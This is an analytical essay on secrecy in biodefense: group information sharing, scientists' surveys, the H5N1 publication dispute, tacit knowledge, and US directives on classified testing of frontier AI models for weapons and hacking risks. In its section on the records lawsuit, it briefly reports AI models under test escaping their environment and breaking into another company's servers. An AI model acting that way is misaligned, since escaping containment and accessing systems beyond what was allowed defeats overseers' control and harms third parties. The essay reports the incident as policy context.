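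The figure of eight does not measure how much compartments harm decisions in practice, because experimenters design these tasks so that the unshared facts reverse the decision. In a real agency, a withheld report may be redundant or wrong, or may only confirm what everyone thinks. The tasks are also short and low-stakes. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) draws on data from 145 people in 29 teams of five, who spent about seven minutes on the problem. Biodefense staff may have months, and they exchange written reports as well as talking.

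Laboratory conditions are also easier than compartmented work because participants can say anything. They fail because they don't think to mention a fact or don't see that it matters. A person with compartmented information may know exactly why a fact matters and still not be allowed to tell the others in the room. The usual advice to groups, such as asking each member what they know that others don't, wouldn't help that person, and following it might be a security breach.

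Compartments can also hide who knows what. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) tests AI agents on a puzzle with 12 possible answers, with the clues split among them. It cites research showing that human groups coordinate better when members know who has access to which expertise. A health official who doesn't know that a compartment exists can't ask the right person to check it. Liaison officers probably help even when they can't pass on the contents, because they know whom to ask.

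Much of the newer research is on ways to get group members to share facts that only they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) is a large preregistered experiment in which a language model acts as the group's facilitator. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* suggests that software could identify facts that only one person holds and encourage that person to share them. Either tool would need access to everyone's information, or at least to the whole conversation. In secret work, it would therefore need clearance for every compartment involved.

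Agencies already have a human version of this, a senior official with access to everything. The profile is no longer hidden from that one person, who can still choose wrongly, as the CIA aide who heard both sides on Curveball did.

Researchers could test the effect of access rules directly without using real secrets. They could give groups of biodefense staff a fictional outbreak, with the decisive facts spread among the members of each group. Some groups would talk freely, others would follow a mock access list, and a third set could pass on restricted facts only as short sanitised warnings, like the one that might have reached the veterinarian in the pig farm example. Comparing the first two sets would show how much harm the rules do beyond the ordinary failings of group discussion, and the third would show how much of that harm a good summary can undo.

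## What biodefense professionals and academic biologists say about sharing

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, so most of what outsiders know about how access rules affect biodefense staff comes from asking them. Nondisclosure agreements keep the best examples on both sides of the argument out of their answers. Someone with a clearance can complain about secrecy in general, but can't describe a withheld report that would have changed a decision or a leak that helped an enemy.

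### What analysts say about their work

Kathleen Vogel (not the Vogel who wrote the history of Detrick) is a biochemist who became a scholar of science and technology. For a book on how American agencies assess biological weapons, she interviewed intelligence analysts and policymakers, and found "taken-for-granted assumptions and blind spots", according to Georgia Tech (2013). In September 2012 she helped bring current and former intelligence staff from the United States and Britain together with academics at a workshop in London. One aim was to challenge the belief that people can discuss how to assess these weapons only in highly classified settings.

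The intelligence staff quoted anonymously in Vogel and Knight's *Analytic Outreach for Intelligence* (2015) complained at least as much about time and priorities as about classification. A July 2008 ODNI directive instructed analysts to seek out experts outside the agencies, but one analyst called it "pretty much an unfunded mandate". Few offices did much to follow it, partly because they had to arrange clearances and justify their choice of academic. Biological weapons were often "last on the list" for managers. Analysts spent their days writing short reports on current events, which one participant called "intelligence journalism", and had little time to build knowledge of a subject.

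Some also said that analysts didn't always trust each other with information and databases. One, a former specialist in analytic methods, described the job as being a "therapist for analysts". Joint projects got stuck because each agency had an interest in defending what it had already written. Everyone in such a dispute may hold the right clearances, so wider access would not settle it.

In November 2006, ODNI set up the Biological Sciences Experts Group, the kind of advisory group that the Silberman-Robb commission had wanted. But its members needed clearances and met in classified spaces, which Vogel and Knight considered limitations. A biologist who didn't want a clearance could not take part, much as with the microbiologists' committee of the 1960s.

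People who accept an invitation to a workshop on opening up intelligence probably favour openness more than the colleagues who stay away. Anonymity lets them speak frankly, but readers can't tell whether several complaints come from several agencies or a single office. Researchers can also study analysts by working alongside them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Secrecy, and Intelligence Assessments*, two scholars who did this reflect on what outsiders can learn from secret communities. Such observers see more of the daily work, but they need the agencies' permission.

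### Giving attackers ideas, or keeping defenders ignorant

The 80,000 Hours collection, the source of the paperclip example, contains eleven anonymous answers on handling dangerous information. The contributors include policymakers in national governments, funders and researchers, but only the paperclip expert mentions working in government. That expert saw an advantage in being inside government, because people there can get critical information to those who can change policy. Readers can't tell which of the others hold clearances, so the answers are better evidence of the range of opinion in the field than of how secret work affects people.

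The most cautious expert worried that talking about a threat might inspire an attacker, which some in the field call an attention hazard. This expert pointed out that in the early 1940s, even the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was a closely guarded secret. The expert would speak publicly about biological threats only when there was no other way to reach the people who needed to hear. Another expert was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it.

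Other experts thought the field was already too secretive. One had found it "surprisingly difficult even to define the problem" on entering biosecurity, because nobody would say what it was. This expert thought secrecy led people to misjudge risks, kept useful people out and made outsiders doubt that the danger was real. A second expert complained that a few specialists had gained great influence by controlling sensitive information, and that when their reasoning could be checked, they made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. This expert still kept the specialists' secrets, to remain someone others could work with.

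Experts disagree partly about attackers. One argued that anyone able to exploit an advance in biotechnology can already read the scientific literature, and that people without those skills would gain little from hearing about it. Another thought that stories about garage-built plagues inspire more people than an honest account of how slow, expensive and unreliable such work is. But the cautious expert fears that an attacker will become interested, even without learning any technique, and nobody can count the people who never had the idea. According to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*, researchers who polled 59 experts on the threat from biological weapons got "quite diverse" answers.

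Several experts favoured giving details to security officials, a more general account to the wider field and less still to the public. This would satisfy most people on both sides of the debate about sharing if officials knew in advance who could help with defence, but they often don't. For example, a honeybee specialist turned out to be able to explain yellow rain.

Governments withhold some information for reasons that have little to do with danger. One expert said that they usually avoid accusing other countries of having weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later. A scientist who gets no answer to a question can't tell whether the information could help terrorists or would only cause diplomatic embarrassment.

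### An intelligence writer's offer to biologists

James Petro, who later defended threat characterization research, was a graduate student at a military intelligence college in 2004, when the CIA's journal published his article *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*. He described relations between the intelligence agencies and biologists as "nearly nonexistent" and argued against copying nuclear secrecy. The government had been able to control fission research, he wrote, because the field was young and had only a handful of experts, whom it could fund and recruit. Biology had tens of thousands of researchers around the world. He warned that general restrictions on it "could be disastrous", because findings in one field support work in seemingly unrelated ones, including work on vaccines.

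Petro suggested that the agencies brief scientists who had clearances, teach others how terrorists and foreign states had sought weapons, and share unclassified data on dangerous agents with people developing countermeasures. He thought the security side would have to make the first move. In return, the agencies might attract better recruits and hear sooner about foreign researchers making suspicious requests for materials or information. The exchange was sensible, but a biologist with foreign students could easily have read the last part as a request to inform on them.

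In 2002 the Pentagon drafted rules that would have given its programme managers more say over what the laboratories it funded could publish, but dropped them after scientists objected. Leaders of the National Academies and the American Society for Microbiology also opposed a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research, because nobody could say precisely what belonged in it.

They accepted some withholding. That same year the Academies removed a chapter from a study of agricultural bioterrorism and would show it only to people with a need to know. The authors and the Department of Agriculture had agreed that the chapter could help someone plan an attack. Scientists were evidently more willing to accept the rule when they helped apply it.

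### What biologists told the surveys

In 2007 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the National Research Council surveyed life scientists about *dual-use research*, legitimate work that someone could misuse to cause harm. Of the 10,000 AAAS members invited, 1,570 (15.7 per cent) completed the questionnaire. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* lists the changes respondents made because they feared someone might use their research for bioterrorism. Respondents could choose more than one change.

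| Change | Number | Share of the 1,744 who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Said less in conversation about their research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided not to collaborate with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Dropped a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Did not seek funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left an area of research | 49 | 3% |
| Altered a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Altered a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
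| Decided not to present at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided not to submit a manuscript | 24 | 1% |
| At least one of these | 260 | 15% |

The total surprised most members of the committee that ran the survey. In an informal poll at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in March 2008, 43 of 59 people had guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had done anything of the kind.

Most of these changes happened before a journal could have noticed them. By 2008 the microbiologists' society had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for its journals. Authors modified four of them over dual-use concerns, and two more went unpublished because the authors would not give the full methods the society required.

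The 15 per cent may well be too high for the profession as a whole. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with agents on the government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally be doing so at the time. Some respondents were probably remembering older work or had misunderstood the list. The committee also suspected that scientists interested in the subject were more likely to reply. If none of those who did not reply had changed anything, the share among all those invited would be under 3 per cent.

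Government scientists were more likely than academics to have made a change (21 per cent versus 12 per cent). They were also more than twice as likely to say that their current research could be misused, which would explain much of the difference. Working close to secrecy rules may also have made them more careful.

In the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), respondents disagreed widely about how likely dual-use research was to help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years. The mean estimate was 28 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Forty per cent thought that journal articles contained enough information for someone with college-level training to make a harmful agent. Nearly 90 per cent wanted the scientist leading a project to make the first check for possible misuse, and 57 per cent wanted journals to have a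 policy on dual-use papers. The report concluded that there might be considerable support for oversight that scientists design and run themselves.

Biologists were warier of the police. After the anthrax letters, Congress considered new rules for laboratories that held dangerous agents. Ron Atlas, the president-elect of the microbiologists' society, said in Schatz's *When the FBI Asks, Should Scientists Tell?* that he was less worried about FBI visits to universities than about growing scrutiny of everyone who studied dangerous pathogens.

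The FBI later helped with a survey of scientists' attitudes, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in 2008 in *FAS Releases Survey Results on the Attitudes of Scientists Toward Law Enforcement*. The organisers sent it to 10,969 AAAS members, and 1,332 (about 12 per cent) completed it. Of these, 76 per cent thought that law enforcement officers did not understand their work, and 71 per cent thought that the agencies cared more about restricting research than about its scientific value. 63 per cent thought officers were overzealous and interested in censorship, and 55 per cent expected restrictions on publishing.

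Only 15 per cent of the scientists surveyed had ever dealt with law enforcement professionally, so most were going by reputation. Respondents were willing to help in some situations, and said that relations would improve if agents made an appointment or went through a head of department. The organisers gave a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, but that does not account for bias in who responded. Scientists who disliked the FBI may have been keener to answer, or those who distrusted it most may have refused to fill in a survey it had helped to design.

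Both surveys predate the bird flu dispute and the COVID-19 pandemic, either of which could have changed scientists' minds.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, to *Science* and *Nature*. Both had identified mutations that let the virus spread through the air between mammals. The US government had helped fund the work, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel of experts it had set up in 2005, to review the papers before publication.

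The board had little experience of stopping publication. It reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, according to the National Academies. It approved publication of one of them, a 2005 paper on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, but suggested changes to the text, which *Science* did not make.

This time the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details" that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials planned to give the full versions to scientists and health workers with a legitimate need for them. That would have been a need-to-know system for unclassified biology, with recipients in many countries. The government did not find a workable way to run one, so the choice was again between classifying the research and leaving it unrestricted.

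Luiggi reported in *H5N1 Insiders Speak Out* that early in 2012 the government asked the board to review revised manuscripts with new and clarified material. At the end of March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. In its public explanation, the board said the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, that knowing the mutations might help health workers watch for dangerous strains, and that countries cooperate on flu by sharing information freely.

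Intelligence agencies had also given members a classified briefing. The government did not publish its contents, so outsiders can't tell whether it made an attack seem less likely or had no effect on the vote. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist and one of the six dissenters, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce the result it did.

The intelligence agencies became involved only after the board had issued its first advice. In *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, an International Security policy brief based on her research into the dispute, Kathleen Vogel wrote that key units responsible for assessing biological threats had no access to the manuscripts or the board's deliberations. The board, made up largely of scientists, decided who saw the papers, and unusually, it was analysts with security clearances who were left out.

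The analysts reacted much as biologists do when officials withhold something from them. They suspected the board of having an agenda and conflicts of interest, and they doubted its expertise. But Kathleen Vogel (2013), in *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments*, concluded that the analysts themselves lacked the resources to evaluate such experiments or to judge between scientists who disagreed. She wanted a new forum where analysts and a wider range of experts could debate the question with a mediator.

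The National Academies noted that many of the scientists and security experts who objected to the bird flu work did so because they thought it was unsafe. Removing the methods from a paper does not make a virus less likely to escape from the laboratory that made it, so neither outcome of the board's vote on publication could have satisfied those critics.

In 2013 scientists in California decided on their own to withhold the genetic sequence of a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism. They believed that no antidote worked against its toxin, but researchers later found that existing antitoxins did. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the discoverers knew, but it made it harder for other laboratories to discover the mistake.

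### Know-how that nobody writes down

Kathleen Vogel mainly criticized the bird flu board for judging the danger from the text of the papers. Its members talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka, but didn't visit the laboratories or interview at length the people who had done the experiments. So they couldn't tell how much the work had depended on *tacit knowledge*, skills people learn by practice or by watching someone else and often can't put into words.

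Vogel argued in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal, that intelligence agencies overrate written instructions and equipment that anyone can buy, and underrate experience and teamwork. In 2002, for example, scientists in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and members of Congress denounced the published paper as a blueprint for terrorists. But the experiment worked only after the team learned to recognise by eye and feel when one of its preparations was ready. Others who lacked that skill could not repeat it, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

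At the London workshop, an intelligence officer said that buyers can use ready-made laboratory products without understanding them, but may then not know what to do when something goes wrong. Another officer asked why there had been so few biological attacks if the means were so widely available. According to journalists, al-Qaeda had spent about $2,000 on biological weapons and nearly $500,000 on the attacks of September 2001.

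Paul Martin, a sociologist at the University of Sheffield, told the workshop that new biotechnologies had typically taken 35 years to become useful. Much of that delay may come from companies having to make products that are safe, legal and profitable. A terrorist can ignore those conditions, so the 35-year figure is limited evidence of how long misuse would take.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, used the idea of tacit knowledge to study weapons programmes and concluded that compartmentalization had held some of them back. According to Vogel and Knight's report of her talk, the American programme had several ways of passing on know-how. For example, one of the scientists who had developed something would move with it to the next stage and help the new team with any problems. The Soviet programme was larger and lasted 60 years, compared with about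 25 for the American one, but its managers kept groups apart for secrecy, and it struggled to use what its people knew. South Africa's smaller programme had the money and expertise to develop potent weapons, but it was managed similarly and produced little that was new.

Comparing whole countries can't separate the effect of compartmentalization from everything else that made Soviet science difficult, including fear of superiors. The American programme didn't always share well either, since Forest Huddleson kept his brucellosis vaccine method from Detrick for years. Comparing institutes within the Soviet programme gives better evidence. Ouagrham-Gormley found that the few institutes whose managers got around the rigid rules were more successful and inventive than the others, although they all worked under the same government.

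If a written method is not enough to repeat an experiment, publishing it helps a beginner less than officials fear. But a trained virologist, or a government that employs one, already has much of the know-how and may need only the missing details. If compartments stopped Soviet scientists from learning from each other, they probably do the same to people working on defences.

### RAND's reply

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge gives a false sense of security. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working bomb, as well as past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they list the elements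 that make a technical project succeed, and they argue that an AI model can put each one into words.

They then questioned three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a demanding virology task. They judged the models' instructions accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They want tests of AI models to cover every element on their list.

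This seriously challenges one part of Kathleen Vogel's case. A reader can't put questions to a journal article, but a model can prompt a user for details of what happened, list possible causes and propose a next step, which is some of what an experienced colleague does. The bomb is a weaker comparison, because living organisms are less predictable than chemicals. The dialogues also show only what the models could explain, not whether a beginner could carry it out. Someone may read a correct description of how a preparation should look and still fail to recognise it.

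The models in the study are now two years old, and current ones are much more capable, so they can probably explain such work better than the dialogues show. If good explanations can replace even part of an apprenticeship, a published method is more useful to a beginner now than in 2012. The bird flu board's first recommendation would then be easier to defend than when the board abandoned it.

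## US orders on who tests AI models for weapons risks

Governments will want to know how well an AI model can explain laboratory work to a beginner. A realistic test may need secret information about what attackers have tried. Between October 2023 and June 2026, the White House issued five documents about who should test *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Joe Biden issued the first two, and Donald Trump cancelled both.

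| Document | Who tests, and for what | Classification of the tests | Who gets the results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers test their own models, including for help with biological weapons | None set | The federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Commerce for a range of risks, the National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking, Energy for nuclear; three agencies plan chemical and biological tests | Classified, except Commerce's and some of Energy's | Commerce's testing institute, within the secrecy rules | Rescinded June 2026 |
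| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Commerce, with other agencies, for national security risks including biological ones | Commerce's are unclassified | Not set | A plan, not an order |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | The NSA and others, for hacking ability only | Classified | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | In force |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, 5 June 2026 | Defense and intelligence agencies, for the reliability and security of AI they use | Varies | White House officials review the methods | In force |

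Neither of the two directives in force mentions biological weapons.

### Biden's order and memorandum

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the largest AI models report the results of their own safety tests to the government. These included results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. The order also required the Energy Department to build tools for assessing whether AI could add to nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

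The duty to report applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Evo 2, which Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls the largest biological model of its time, took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the general threshold but more than 22 times the biological one. It came out in February 2025, too late for the rule to apply. Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished them.

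Memorandum 25 directed government agencies to test AI models themselves. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering risks including hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, was to run classified tests of hacking ability. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, was to test whether models could increase nuclear and radiological dangers.

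Classified testing of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks was at an earlier stage. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for it, and Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable facilities. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats and help interpret the results. The roadmap had to consider how to keep outsiders from mistaking the tests for weapons development, as critics had feared would happen with Homeland Security's laboratory research in 2004.

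The memorandum told agencies to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the usual rules on clearances and need-to-know.

Those deadlines for biology fell in May and July 2025, after Trump took office but before he replaced the memorandum. The memorandum's text can't show whether anyone wrote the roadmap or opened the pilot, and it did not require anyone to make either public.

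### Why nuclear tests had to be secret

When a model gives a confident answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, a tester without a clearance can't tell whether it is right. A cleared weapons designer can, but marking the answer correct would confirm a secret. Nuclear weapon designs are classified from the moment they are created, so the questions, the marking scheme and perhaps the model's own answers all need protection. A developer can't lawfully put such a test together on ordinary computers, even with help from a retired weapons designer. The practical solution is to test the model where the secrets are kept.

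The Energy Department was testing AI models for weapons risks before Memorandum 25 required it to. Anthropic said in November 2024 that staff at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been testing one of its Claude models in a Top Secret setting since April. The memorandum, issued in October, therefore partly formalized an existing arrangement.

In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations it had written, because it did not want to hand over its customers' real ones. The classifier sorted 96 per cent correctly in preliminary tests. Real conversations may be harder to sort, and the figure doesn't show how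 much the model knew about weapons. But the arrangement dealt fairly well with the problem of the veterinarian and the Secret report, because the agency kept its secrets and passed on a summary that people without access could use.

### Why the same reasoning fits biology less well

Biology has no such rule, and scientists have published most of what a tester would need, so secrecy is rarely necessary just to check whether a model's answer is right. A university virologist without a clearance can write hard questions and mark the answers. Brent and McKelvey did something similar for RAND, and Hopkins points out that the leading companies already run many costly biological tests on their own models.

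There is still a good case for keeping some biological tests secret. Intelligence agencies may know which steps past weapons programmes and terrorist groups failed at. A test built around those steps would probably measure danger better than one based on textbooks, but publishing it would show attackers where to concentrate. They could also learn from detailed results which model to ask.

Secrecy means that fewer people can check the work. Reviewers who could not read Homeland Security's Secret-level model of bioterrorism struggled to judge it, and flaws in a secret test of an AI model could easily go unnoticed for the same reason. A developer whose staff lack clearances may learn that its model failed but not what to fix. Memorandum 25 set out a plan that was sensible on paper, in which Commerce would run unclassified tests of general ability and cleared staff elsewhere in government would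 add the parts that depended on classified intelligence.

### What remains for biology

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept biological risks among those that AI models should be tested for. According to Hopkins's guide for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the plan calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in biological risks. Hopkins welcomed the provision but wanted CAISI to concentrate on dangers that could cause a pandemic. She thought running dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm would cost too much and draw attention to lesser risks.

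Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already given the centre its instructions. They include "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to a House Science Committee (2026) briefing for a hearing on the Action Plan. This instruction and the Action Plan are the clearest remaining public authority for testing AI models for biological risks. The instruction closely resembles the unclassified half of Memorandum 25, but nothing public has replaced the classified half.

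This authority is also weak, because a Commerce Secretary can withdraw an instruction at any time and a plan does not bind agencies as an order does. Developers take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave Commerce access to their major new models before and after release, but did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the tests.

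No public document now assigns classified biological testing of AI models to any agency. The Energy Department and Homeland Security may still be running such tests under their general powers, since cancelling the instruction to test didn't forbid testing.

### An order about hacking

The White House issued Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, after Anthropic raised fears of hacking by revealing that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing software. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists this among the developments that made the administration rethink its hands-off approach.

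The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose those partners together.

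The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a specialised biological model such as Evo 2 would never meet the threshold, however dangerous its biological capabilities became. A general model might qualify because of its hacking skills, and officials could then also test its knowledge of biology, but the order does not call for this.

There were good reasons to deal with hacking first. A model that finds software flaws can do damage within hours, and the same ability helps defenders if they get it early, whereas someone with a model's advice on biology still has to do laboratory work. These reasons explain the order's priorities, but they are poor reasons to leave biology to a department's instruction. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the order could leave gaps in cybersecurity if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the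 review was too short to find the problems.

### Memorandum 11 and its annex

Three days later Trump signed Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", and doesn't assign anyone to test models for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. The Biden assignments, including the nuclear one, are therefore no longer in force, although the NNSA doesn't need a memorandum to work with a willing company.

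In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called the old memorandum outdated and complained that it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It didn't criticise the memorandum's weapons tests. The administration may have dropped the tests simply because they were in a document it wanted to replace.

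Memorandum 11 does require the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to do a lot of testing, but the purpose is to make sure that the AI systems they use are reliable and controllable. A model could pass every such test and still give a terrorist useful advice. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, describes a shift from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to testing within the security agencies. His coauthor Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

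One provision could bring weapons testing back. It directs the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint exercises in which staff attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The stated aim is to protect American AI from threats such as copying by foreign rivals, but an exercise could include questions about weapons.

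The memorandum also promised a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex would be a natural place for nuclear tests, which depend on secrets, and for biological tests based on intelligence, but it could equally be about foreign AI systems or military operations. Outsiders can't tell from the promise of an annex whether anyone has taken over the biological work.

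Congress could settle who tests AI models by passing a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios, it would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have to write plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and report serious safety incidents to the centre. The draft would also override state laws on developing AI models for a period of three years. Having its own statute would make the centre harder to redirect than if it depended on a Commerce Secretary's instructions, but the standards it wrote under the draft would be voluntary. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed this or any other law on testing frontier models.

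### Export controls on two Claude models

Order 14409 rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used a different law to require a licence.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The nonprofit Protect Democracy says in its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. The department let unnamed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again before lifting the controls on 30 June.

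The government gave few public reasons. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter offered no specific national security rationale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told reporters the administration had first asked the company to pause the release, without success. The host of the podcast ChinaTalk said that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had warned the administration about *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service mentions the model's advanced cyber capabilities. These accounts suggest that the government was worried about hacking, but without a stated reason, outsiders cannot rule out concerns about biology.

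Acting within hours was defensible if officials had good evidence that a dangerous model's safeguards had failed. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes the authority. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology, and the essay argues that using a model doesn't release the technology inside it merely because someone might copy the model's abilities from its answers.

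Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of both a trusted, standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar two days before the letter arrived. He wanted qualified outsiders to run mandatory tests for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

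Directives alone may not show what the government does. Later that June, OpenAI limited the release of its new models to partners the government had vetted, although Order 14409 appeared to let developers release models when they liked. OpenAI did so at the government's request, without any public order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. Developers are formally free to refuse, but they have seen what the Commerce Department can do.

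### The framework nobody could read

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The administration acknowledged that the framework was not classified but declined to publish it. The official said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day officials went through the final version with selected companies. Sources briefed on those meetings gave reporters some of the contents, which appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

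- A covered model is a closed one, whose developer does not let others download it, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
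- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official described the framework as a set of tests of hacking ability, which is also what the order requires. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, and someone with access to the framework might be able to settle quickly whether it covers them.

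Leaving out open models matters more for biology than the brief reports suggest. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model from the people who have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore the government's only real chance to influence what they get.

The White House declined to comment to Axios on its reasons for secrecy. Some secrecy is easy to justify. A thief could use a full account of how the government stores unreleased models, and companies would share less if their technical secrets might leak. The government promised them confidentiality in Order 14409. These concerns are reasons to redact passages, but they don't explain why the government would withhold a definition of which models it reviews.

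On 9 September, 28 groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Smaller developers were complaining too, as the headline of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) suggests.

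### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It sued on 1 September after getting no records.

Its lawyers argued that Congress could not oversee a programme whose terms it had not seen, and that companies left out of it could not know why. On safety, they pointed to an incident in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and independent researchers had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. People trying to prevent a repeat could read those accounts, but could not find out whether the government's review tested for the same behaviour.

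The first release, 132 pages from the White House science office, came within two weeks and was almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in it beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director declined in a letter that autumn to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

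An agency can lawfully withhold unclassified records under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which cover trade secrets and internal deliberations, among other things. Those exemptions make more sense for drafts and company data than for final rules that officials have already shown to the companies they affect. Officials who decline to publish an unclassified framework avoid the damage test in Obama's order on classification, at least until a court asks them to justify each exemption.

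Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. If it wins, the public will learn which models the government says it reviews and on what terms, but not what questions the testers ask or whether any of those questions are about biology.

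## How government AI institutes became security bodies

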